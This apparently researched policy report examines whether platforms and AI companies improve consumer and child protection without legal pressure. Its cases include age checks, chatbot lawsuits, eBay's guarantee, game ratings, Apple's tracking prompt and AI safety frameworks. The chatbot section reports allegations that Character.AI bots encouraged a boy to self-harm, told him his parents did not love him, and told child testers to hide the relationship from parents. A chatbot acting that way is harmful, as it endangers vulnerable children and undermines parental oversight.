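Surveys give different estimates of how many children get past age checks. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports that 5 percent of children in Ofcom's research said they had done so and 16 percent thought they could. The charity Internet Matters surveyed 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and put the figure at 32 percent, according to Particle.news' *UK Survey Shows Kids Bypassing Age Checks Under Online Safety Act*. About a quarter of parents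 had allowed it.

The surveys covered different ages, and "getting past a check" may have meant different things in each. Children described tricks to Internet Matters such as giving false birthdates and borrowing logins, which some may not think of as bypassing a check. Minimum ages, at least, seem to have little effect in practice. BBC's *TikTok and YouTube 'not safe enough' for kids, says Ofcom* reports another Ofcom finding, that 84 percent of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one major service with a minimum age of 13.

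Age checks seem to work better on pornography sites. The ten most popular in Britain all have them now, and Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* concludes that they appear to deter children in many cases. These sites have to keep out under-18s, whereas a social media company has to tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds, who are unlikely to have a driving licence or credit card to prove their age.

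The regulator's direct demands produced some further changes. In 2026, after Ofcom asked large platforms to do more, Snap agreed to stop adult strangers from contacting children by default, and Meta and Roblox also promised measures against grooming, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom says major platforms will introduce new child safety measures*. Ofcom still judged TikTok and YouTube not safe enough. In June 2026, the UK government announced that it would ban social media companies from offering their services to under-16s.

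Even if children saw less harmful content, researchers would struggle to show how much this improved their health. A review published by Britain's technology department, DSIT (2026), found little high-quality evidence on whether social media, smartphones or chatbots cause mental health problems in children. This makes it hard to judge the benefits of a ban. Wood also warns that strict age checks can cut children off from useful information and their friends.

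### Chatbots and the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Families have sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and OpenAI, which makes the general-purpose chatbot ChatGPT, alleging that the companies' chatbots contributed to teenagers' deaths. The order of events gives some idea of why the companies acted to protect minors.

| Date | Legal event | Company's action |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
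| December 2024 | Two more families sue Character.AI | It announces a separate model for teenagers and plans parental controls |
| August 2025 | The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sue OpenAI over his death | |
| September 2025 | The FTC opens an inquiry into seven chatbot developers | OpenAI announces parental controls, then introduces them |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
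| 2026 | American states pass 16 chatbot laws | |

According to The Contrarian's *Children in the Machine*, one of the December 2024 lawsuits alleges that chatbots taught a boy known as J.F. to harm himself and told him that his parents did not love him.

OpenAI and Character.AI both announced protections within days of being sued, before any of these state laws took effect. OpenAI announced its controls about a week after the suit, though it said the work was already under way. Character.AI made its most costly change, ending open-ended chats for minors, about two weeks after California's governor signed the state's law. By then a federal judge had also let most of Garcia's case go ahead, so the company faced a real prospect of paying damages. Its announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators.

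The lawsuits also brought bad publicity. The legal scholar Gaia Bernstein told The 74, an education news site, that companies faced pressure from the suits, the "bad PR" they create and the FTC's inquiry. A company that responds within a week may be as worried about losing customers as about paying damages. Meetali Jain, a lawyer in cases against both companies, told Fortune (2025) that "unleashing chatbots on minors is an inherently dangerous thing". Campaigners doubt that the companies would police themselves without such cases.

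European and British rules are a less likely explanation for these changes. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the Online Safety Act clearly covered chatbots outside a social network or search engine, according to *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025). Wood's second study concludes that it is unclear what drove AI companies' recent changes, but suggests that the American lawsuits over children's suicides may have contributed, along with state laws and bills, as Posos Devrani reports. That caution is justified because the lawsuits, publicity and bills arrived so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

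Some protections came before the lawsuits. Google added safeguards against unsafe answers when it opened its Bard chatbot to teenagers in November 2023. The same year, Italy's privacy regulator acted under European data protection law to order the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no way of checking whether users were children.

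Australia offers a clearer case of a regulator prompting changes. eSafety, the online safety regulator, sent AI companion companies legal notices asking how they protected children. One company, Chub AI, withdrew from Australia. Others described improvements they had made or planned since receiving the notice, including limits on free access to chats. They may have planned some of these before the notices arrived, but the regulator had at least asked each company specific questions first.

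It is less clear how well the new protections work. The Heat Initiative, a campaign group, spent 50 hours testing Character.AI with child accounts in 2025, after the company had introduced its first protections for teenagers. Chatbots routinely told the testers posing as children to keep the relationship secret from their parents, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (2026). The company has since ended open-ended chats for minors. This removes more of the risk than a filter does, if the company can tell who is a minor.

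Legislators are now catching up with chatbots. American states considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). Britain plans to make chatbot companies keep under-18s away from features designed for sexually explicit conversation. ITIF, a technology think tank, agrees in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that recent deaths show a need for effective rules. But it opposes age verification and bans, which it says deprive children of a technology's benefits without addressing its risks. It favours parental controls and industry standards instead.

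Parental controls on chatbots have the same weakness as those on social media, in that families have to set them up. OpenAI's work only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and many parents have no reason to do this because they don't know their teenagers use chatbots. Torney (2025), in *Testimony of Robbie Torney*, told the Senate on behalf of the advocacy group Common Sense Media that about seven in ten teenagers reported using AI chatbots, while only 37 percent of their parents knew.

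## When have voluntary protections worked?

Many of the protections that chatbot and social media companies gave children came soon after a lawsuit or a new law. Legal pressure does not explain some other protections as easily. eBay refunds disappointed buyers, American shops learned to turn away children who try to buy violent video games, and Apple limits how apps track iPhone owners. No law required any of this, and outsiders have at least partly measured the results.

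The same four questions help compare such cases. Did the company profit from the protection? Could outsiders measure it? Who could punish those who broke the rules? Was a law expected? If a protection worked when no law was expected, the other answers may show what replaced legal pressure.

### eBay's badge and guarantee

On eBay, people buy from strangers, and in 2012 they traded more than $60 billion worth of goods this way. For years the company mostly let buyers judge sellers by their ratings and bear the risk themselves. It later began giving a "Top Rated" badge to sellers who meet its standards and refunding buyers whose goods never arrive or don't match the description. The refund programme was first called Buyer Protection and is now called the Money Back Guarantee.

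In *Reputation and Regulations*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) examined how eBay's seller badges and buyer protection work together. After eBay added buyer protection, sellers' quality improved and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. The premium buyers would pay sellers with a badge also shrank. The economists estimate that buyer protection raised total welfare, the combined gains of everyone who trades on the site, by 2.9 percent.

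An invented example shows why the badge became less valuable. Suppose a working camera is worth $100 to a buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. If 5 percent of cameras from ordinary sellers are broken, the buyer will pay an ordinary seller up to $95. If only 1 percent of cameras from badged sellers are broken, the buyer will pay them up to $99, so the badge is worth $4. Now suppose eBay refunds four out of five buyers who receive a broken camera. The buyer will then pay an ordinary seller up to $99 and a badged one up to $99.80, so the badge is worth only 80 cents. Honest sellers without a badge gain most, while sellers who have to cover refunds for broken cameras must improve or leave.

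A guarantee may work less well elsewhere. In *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied early online trade in China and built a model in which buyer protection can reduce trust. In their model, buyers who feel protected take more risks, which can attract sellers who want to cheat them.

eBay has a commercial reason to protect its buyers. As Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, explain, a buyer who receives a broken camera may blame eBay as well as the seller, and stop using the site. The seller loses one customer, but eBay loses the commission on everything that customer would have bought from anyone. Nosko and Tadelis tracked people who joined eBay in 2011 and found that a bad purchase was most likely to drive them away if it came early, before they had good experiences to set against it.

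They also ran an experiment in which eBay changed its search results for a random sample of buyers so that better sellers appeared higher. These buyers were significantly more likely to buy again. StubHub's experiment with hidden fees found no similar benefit from showing fees upfront, perhaps because buyers notice a broken camera more than a fee added late in the purchase.

eBay therefore profits from protecting buyers, and it can punish bad sellers by charging them for refunds, showing them lower in search results or expelling them. Outsiders can measure the results only when eBay shares its data, as it did with these economists. No particular bill or lawsuit stands out as the reason for the guarantee. But American law had long let credit card holders dispute charges for goods that never arrived, so eBay was partly promising what many buyers could already get through their bank.

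### Can ratings replace regulation?

Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) draw a much broader conclusion from markets like eBay. In *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation*, they argue that Uber, Airbnb and similar companies have removed the need for regulation in many cases. One traditional reason for licensing taxi drivers, for example, is that passengers can't tell a good driver from a bad one before they get in. If hundreds of earlier passengers have rated the driver, that reason is much weaker.

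Half of Koopman and colleagues' case concerns the failings of regulators. Established companies gain a lot from rules that keep out competitors, while each customer loses only a little, so the companies lobby harder. Regulators also depend on companies for information and often go on to work for them. Koopman and colleagues conclude that rules meant to protect consumers often protect established companies instead. It would therefore be unfair to compare flawed ratings with an ideal regulator, since the alternative may be a taxi commission that limits the number of taxis and rarely hears from passengers.

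*Self-Regulation and Innovation in the Peer-to-Peer Sharing Economy* (Cohen and Sundararajan, 2015) also makes a case for self-regulation, but Sundararajan's version gives the state a larger role. In an article on NYU Stern's website, he proposes giving platforms more regulatory duties through new self-regulatory organisations while keeping some government oversight, which is closer to co-regulation than to relying on ratings alone.

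Illegal drug markets provide good evidence that ratings can work without law, since a buyer can't sue a dealer. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (2021) studies sellers from Evolution, an online drug market whose sudden closure forced them to start again elsewhere. Sellers who had to re-enter a market had ratings about 9 percent lower. Because this difference was unrelated to the quality of their drugs, the researchers could isolate the effect of ratings. They found that higher ratings strongly raised the prices sellers could charge, which gave dealers a financial reason to treat customers well. But ratings did not restrain the people who ran the platform. Evolution closed because its administrators disappeared with the money they were holding for buyers and sellers.

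Ratings on legal sites also have weaknesses. On eBay, a seller's score is the percentage of ratings that are positive. Among the sellers Nosko and Tadelis studied, the median score was 100 percent, and a seller with 98 percent was in roughly the bottom tenth. Buyers left negative feedback on only 0.39 percent of 44 million American purchases in October 2011, but opened formal disputes over more than 1 percent, even though opening a dispute takes more effort. Many unhappy buyers must therefore have left no negative feedback.

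One reason was that buyers feared sellers. Until eBay banned the practice in May 2008, sellers could retaliate by leaving negative feedback about the buyer. Even after that, some sellers harassed buyers who criticised them, and one sued. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018) found in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* that the overall quality of the marketplace improved after the ban.

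Nosko and Tadelis found a better measure of sellers by dividing positive ratings by all sales, including those that buyers did not rate. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one made 120 sales and the other 150. eBay shows a score of 99 percent for both, although 82.5 percent of the first seller's sales received a positive rating, compared with 66 percent of the second's. The new measure predicted whether buyers would return to eBay, and the economists used it to rank sellers in their experiment. Only eBay could calculate it, because buyers could not see how many sales had gone unrated.

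The most useful information about sellers therefore belonged to the platform, which decided how to use it. eBay also decides what its badge means. According to the American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026), eBay redesigned the badge because it thought the original relied too much on feedback about things sellers couldn't control, such as a courier strike. The change may well be fairer to sellers, but buyers had no part in the decision.

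Outside certification can also provide assurance that reputation can't. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026) analyses 960,029 eBay listings. Sellers with better reputations commanded higher relative prices when they had graded the quality of their own goods, but not when an outside institution had done the grading. Buyers seem to rely on a seller's reputation mainly when they have to take the seller's word about quality.

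Stemler (2017), in *The Myth of the Sharing Economy and Its Implications for Regulating Innovation*, objects that platforms have used claims of self-regulation to escape ordinary rules. Airbnb presents its hosts as local people renting out spare space, but much of its revenue comes from professionals with full-time listings. Ratings also record only what guests notice. Guests can rate a dirty kitchen, but few check whether the smoke alarm works, and neighbours disturbed by noise can't leave a rating. Koopman and colleagues have a good argument against rules that duplicate what customers can see for themselves, but it is much weaker for hidden dangers and for harm to other people.

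### Keeping violent games from children

American video-game companies began rating their games under threat of legislation. At a Senate hearing in 1993, a senator warned that Congress would regulate the industry if it could not regulate itself. Cusumano and colleagues recount that Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill to create a government ratings commission and said he would push it through unless the industry acted first. The companies then created the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB). A publisher paid $500 and submitted a half-hour tape of its game's most graphic scenes. A small group of adults from the New York area watched the tape and chose a rating. Games rated M, for "mature", are meant for people aged 17 and over. The board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for hiding relevant material.

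The threat of regulation quickly produced labels, but shops mostly ignored them. In June 1999 President Clinton asked for a study of how companies marketed violent entertainment to children, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Goes Undercover to Study Ratings Enforcement by Entertainment Industry* (2013). The FTC sent teenagers into shops without their parents, and 85 percent bought an M-rated game. The agency also found that companies had deliberately advertised adult products to children, which surprised even some of the companies' executives, according to *Statement of Chairman Leibowitz on the Commission's Sixth Follow-up Report*.

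The FTC repeated its tests for more than a decade. The table shows the percentage of teenage testers who were able to buy each product. The figures come from FTC (2003), the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009) and the FTC's announcement of its 2012 results.

| Product | 2000 | 2003 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-rated video games | 85% | 69% | 20% | 13% |
| CDs with explicit lyrics | 85% | 83% | 72% | 47% |
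| Cinema tickets for R-rated films | 46% | 36% | 28% | 24% |
| DVDs of R-rated films | not tested | 81% | just over half | 30% |

Children could at first buy M-rated games and explicit CDs about equally easily, and the FTC monitored sales of both, but game sales to children fell far more because shops had better systems for preventing them. By 2009, all eight major game retailers the FTC questioned had a policy against selling M-rated games to under-17s, and seven had tills that prompted the cashier to ask for identification. Most also belonged to a council run by the ratings board, which sent its own undercover shoppers to their stores twice a year. A policy alone achieved little. Kmart and Borders said they would not sell explicit music to under-17s, but the FTC's testers bought it there as easily as anywhere else.

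Enforcement differed between games and DVDs even within one company. In 2012, Target refused to sell an M-rated game to any of 37 testers but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the testers who tried to buy them. Target's general concern for children can't explain that gap, since both products carried the same age limit.

Shops also lost little money by refusing to sell M-rated games to teenagers. Only 16 percent of games sold in 2008 were M-rated, three-quarters of players were adults, and a teenager who was turned away could return with a parent. Large chains had more to lose from bad publicity than small shops did. The FTC reported that in the winter of 2005–06, large chains sold M-rated games to 35 percent of testers, compared with 63 percent at local and regional shops.

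The FTC had no power to fine a shop for selling an M-rated game to a child. But its tests produced a public measure, often broken down by chain, that the industry had not chosen and could not improve by rewriting its own code of conduct. In 2009, for example, the FTC reported that Toys "R" Us had sold M-rated games to 44 percent of testers, while GameStop and Target had refused about nine in ten. Publicity did not reliably improve compliance, however. The share of testers who were able to buy explicit CDs rose from 56 percent in 2008 to 72 percent in 2009, although the FTC had been publishing the figures for years.

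The president of the National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaign group, said in a statement carried by Worthplaying that the group's "consistent pressure" on the games industry had played a significant role in its improvement. Legal pressure is at least as plausible an explanation. Several states passed laws against selling violent games to minors between 2003 and 2008, when game sales to testers fell from 69 to 20 percent. Those laws were aimed at games, not CDs or DVDs, so the industry under the most specific threat also improved the most. This fits the moderate version of the claim about legal pressure.

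Shops kept up a voluntary check on video game sales after the legal threat had largely gone, which is some evidence against the claim that such protections last only as long as the threat. Courts repeatedly blocked state laws restricting the sale of violent games to minors, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's as a violation of free speech. Shops then had little reason to fear such a law. But when the FTC tested them again between April and June 2012, they sold M-rated games to 13 percent of underage testers, the same share as in 2010. The evidence is limited because one year is a short test, and leaving on a till prompt to check a buyer's age takes almost no effort.

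The system did not protect children online. In 2009, all six retail websites the FTC examined let customers buy M-rated games with gift cards, which children could buy with cash. The board had not rated most mobile games, and AT&T, Sprint and Verizon gave no ratings for the ones they sold. The tests also measured only whether a teenager could buy a game alone in a shop, not how many children played violent games that a parent or older brother had bought. The industry that built this system later produced Britain's loot box principles, which were widely ignored.

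### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to get permission before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. The person can choose "Allow" or "Ask App Not to Track". If they refuse, Apple withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Previously, apps could read this code unless the phone's owner had found and changed a setting to block it.

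About a year after Apple began requiring apps to ask permission to track users, the measurement company Flurry estimated that only about a quarter of users allowed it. Other companies reported higher figures, partly because some counted only people who had seen the permission prompt. Meta told investors that the change would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion. Advertisers had ignored most Do Not Track signals, but an app could not get Apple's advertising identifier if the user refused.

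Apps can still track people by other means. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 British iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple blocked the identifier as promised, but the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before. Many still collected details such as the phone's model and settings, which companies can combine into a "fingerprint" that identifies the device. The researchers found some apps fingerprinting devices in breach of Apple's rules. They also found that the company's definition of tracking left out some of Apple's own data collection.

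There is some evidence that the prompt reduced harm as well as data collection. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) compared American postcodes with different shares of iPhone users, before and after the change. A 10 percent higher share of iPhone users was associated with a fall of about 3 percent in financial fraud complaints. Fraudsters who can buy less personal data may find it harder to choose and deceive their victims. iPhone owners tend to be richer, but this can't by itself explain why complaints fell when the prompt arrived. Something else that changed for richer areas in 2021 could explain the fall, and the pandemic makes that year difficult to study.

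Apple had good commercial reasons to introduce the prompt, and most of the cost fell on other companies. Apple markets iPhones partly on their privacy, and it competes with Meta by selling ads in its App Store. Developers who earn less from ads may also start charging for their apps, and Apple takes a commission on those payments.

European competition authorities objected to how Apple made apps ask users for permission to track them. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found the method neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's prompt did not satisfy European privacy law, so other companies' apps had to show a second one. Users therefore had to agree twice to be tracked, although they could refuse just once. The authority also found that Apple had treated its own apps more leniently. Italy's authority fined Apple about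 €98 million in December 2025 on similar grounds. Apple denies favouring its own apps and says that its services don't track people across other companies' apps.

Both the EU and California had privacy laws in force by 2021, but neither required Apple's prompt, and advertisers had operated under those laws without anything like it. Since then, legal pressure has partly worked against the prompt, and in late 2025 Apple warned that it might have to withdraw the feature in Europe. The rulings are a reason to look more closely at protections that also hurt a company's rivals. They don't show that competition law and privacy are incompatible, because Apple can still keep a prompt that treats everyone alike.

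### What the successes share

The table adds three cases from earlier in the report: Google's verification of its advertisers, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and Britain's loot box principles.

| Case | Did the company profit? | Could outsiders measure it? | Who could punish defectors? | Was a law in prospect? | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay's guarantee | Yes, buyers return | Only with eBay's data | eBay | No specific one | Yes |
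| Game ratings in shops | Not directly, but the cost was low | Yes, by test purchases | Ratings board and store managers | Yes, until 2011 | Yes, in shops |
| Apple's prompt | Yes | Partly | Apple | No law requiring it | Partly |
| Google's verification | Unclear | Hardly | Google | No specific one known | Probably |
| Responsible Care | Unclear | Yes, from compulsory data | Nobody in practice | Yes | No |
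| British loot box principles | No | Yes, by playing the games | App stores, which did not act | A vague threat | No |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that in every success someone could punish defectors and had a reason to do it, or at least little to lose by it. The threat of a law does not separate the two groups. Responsible Care and the loot box principles both began under some threat and failed anyway, while eBay protected its buyers without an obvious one. Measurement doesn't separate them either, because researchers could measure both failures quite well. There are only six cases, chosen because they are well documented, so the link between punishment and success should be tested elsewhere before it is treated as a rule.

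Apple provides examples of both sides of the pattern. It enforces its tracking rule in software, which costs it little, but it has left many games that break its loot box rule in the App Store, where it takes a share of the sales.

eBay's guarantee and Apple's prompt are enough to refute the strong version of the claim, that platforms never improve consumer protection without law. eBay's guarantee also counts against the durability version, since it has lasted for well over a decade and no specific law seems to have kept it in place. Game ratings support the moderate version in how they began, and count modestly against the durability version in how they survived the Supreme Court's ruling. Google's verification could join the cases against the moderate version, but too little is known about Google's reasons.

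The moderate claim, that platforms improve protection *mainly* under legal pressure, still holds because it allows for exceptions and because none of these required a company to give up a large and lasting source of its own income. eBay policed its sellers, Apple policed other companies' apps, and game shops gave up a small part of their sales. By contrast, Meta would give up such income by blocking every unverified advertiser, and StubHub did so for a year and a half before it went back to hiding its fees.

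## Have AI companies kept their safety pledges, and what has the law added?

At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their most powerful AI models for dangers before release, protect the models from theft and tell the public what the models can do. Eight more companies made similar promises that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. These promises restrained the companies' main business, unlike eBay's guarantee or Apple's tracking prompt, and they set no penalty for companies that broke them.

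### The White House commitments

Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that AI companies agreed to look for dangers but did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release a model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The three questions on this commitment were whether a company had security practices for its weights, had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limited access to people who needed it.

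A company scored a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

The 16 companies averaged about 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent. The table shows how many companies earned the point on some of the questions.

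| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share safety information with governments | 2 of 16 |
| Test for every type of risk listed | 2 of 16 |
| Detect threats from their own staff | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway. Securing model weights had the lowest average of the eight commitments, 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero on it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but its scores for individual companies rule that out.)

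A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have an excellent programme for detecting disloyal staff, keep it secret to avoid helping thieves, and score zero. The July 2023 text also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one may have had little to do.

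Other scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or images got all four points for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. OpenAI got both points for rewarding outsiders who find flaws. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's reward programme excluded flaws in the models themselves. OpenAI may have changed the programme by December, or the questions may have been too easy to satisfy.

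The scores also don't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. The White House created no way to monitor the companies, so there is no official record of what each did before and after signing.

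Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI reportedly rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week, and a whistleblower said staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Testing a model this way comes close to symbolic compliance. Amazon's head of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, defended the commitments as a foundation for the companies' work with governments.

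### Who published a safety framework?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This pledge was easier to check than the earlier ones. Each framework would define the level at which a model's risks became intolerable, and the company would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Four more companies signed later.

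Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Naver, a South Korean company, published one in 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before the Paris summit. Elon Musk's xAI released only a draft on 10 February 2025, as the summit opened, and promised a final version within three months. The final version is dated 20 August, according to the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Mistral AI, the leading French developer, had published no framework when the summit opened.

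In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) counts twelve developers that have now published a framework. That is a better record than Britain's loot box principles achieved, and no law required most of these companies to publish when they did. But publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to keep, because a framework takes little effort to write and the company chooses what goes in it. The companies also faced some legal pressure. The European Union had passed its AI Act, and California's legislature had approved a strict AI safety bill in 2024 before the governor vetoed it.

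### How companies revised their frameworks

Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks at the seven companies that had published more than one. He counted a commitment as weakened if, for example, it covered fewer cases, set a vaguer threshold or replaced "must" with "may". He also counted a commitment as weakened if a change strengthened it in some ways and weakened it in others.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
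|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve revisions he studied, including four not shown here, the companies weakened, removed or moved 230 existing commitments and strengthened 77, so about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments were of the first kind. They also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, there were 250 improvements, slightly more than the 230 commitments weakened, removed or moved. Each commitment counts equally in these totals, whether it is a minor reporting promise or a promise to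 stop training a dangerous model.

Some of the losses were important. Google DeepMind's framework had set a threshold for AI that sped up AI research, giving twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The new version removed the figure and dates, referring only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described the thresholds as sharper. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but the next version of its framework left this to the company's discretion.

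OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended looser commitments by pointing to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to relax its safeguards, after announcing this publicly, if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic loosened promises that had not depended on what other developers did, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued. StubHub had the same problem when it showed full prices and its rivals didn't. The companies' argument may be correct, but it means that these promises weaken as competition grows, which is when the public most needs them.

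Readers of the companies' announcements would have missed many of the changes. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts omitted 30 percent of the changes and mentioned only the general subject of another 34 percent, for instance by reporting that safeguards had become "less prescriptive". Companies were also less open about weakening commitments, failing to clearly identify 70 percent of weakened commitments compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since staff who write announcements may simply be proudest of what is new.

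Anthropic has published marked-up copies of most of its revisions, showing every deletion and insertion. This is the most open method in the study, but Anthropic did not use it for version 3.0, its largest revision. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

The study's main weakness is that no second person independently judged the changes. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify them and to check the results, although he reviewed the disputed cases himself. The models' classifications agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker but less well on how clearly a company had announced the change. Weaker wording also doesn't prove that a company has become less careful in practice.

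The timing suggests that companies did not loosen their promises only because politicians lost interest. Anthropic made the first large revision to its commitments in October 2024, while President Biden's order on AI safety was still in force, and weakened far more of them than it strengthened. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OpenAI loosened its framework a few months later. Companies were also still learning how to test models in these years, so some of their early promises may have been impractical.

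### Which promises became legal duties?

California's SB 53 was the first American state law specifically on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. The legislature found that leading companies had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Illinois has also enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act covers developers that offer powerful general-purpose models in Europe, even if they are based elsewhere.

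| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks, usually by giving regulators a framework |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
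| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, since 2 August 2026 |

These laws turned some of the White House promises into duties. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they test for catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased model weights, the area where companies scored worst in 2024. They must also publish certain facts about each new model, though the law firm ZwillGen explains that the document companies already issue with a model can satisfy this duty. Companies had promised to share information with governments, and they must now report serious incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It does not require companies to reward outsiders who find flaws or to help citizens understand the technology.

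Most importantly, a company can now break the law by breaking its own framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that the state can monitor and enforce. Since each company still writes its own framework, the law is close to co-regulation. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, as the law against breaking privacy policies did.

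Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks at least once a year, send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, and explain how and why the framework changed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it must still obey the Act.

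A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum European fine of $1.5 billion. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the company would have to commit 1,500 violations to owe as much there. A $1 million fine may matter more to such a company for the publicity than for the money.

### Has reporting improved?

California's SB 53 requires a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This requirement does not seem to have made revisions much clearer. Zhu found that companies had not clearly identified 60 percent of the changes in the three revisions before 2026 for which they published an account, and 67 percent in the five after the law took effect. There are too few revisions to say that the law made things worse.

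One reason is that a company can justify a revision without listing what changed. It might explain why it wanted a more flexible framework without mentioning that it had dropped a test. Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic partly does this in a separate document, which describes how it complies with SB 53 and lists changes. But it has withdrawn the document's three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the list.

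xAI's record is harder to reconcile with the law. It revised its framework in June 2026, weakening, removing or moving 24 commitments, and Zhu found no account of the revision. He does not allege that xAI broke the law, which leaves room for argument about what counts as a material change.

There is also little sign so far that the new laws have led companies to promise less. Before 2026, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them, and since then 72 percent have. The drop is too small to attribute to the laws, particularly because Meta's revision accounts for many of the recent improvements.

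A separate California law, AB 2013, requires companies to describe the data they use to train AI. OpenAI and Google published documents because of the law, but the documents revealed little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) found that OpenAI's was short and made general statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data", and that Google's was similarly brief.

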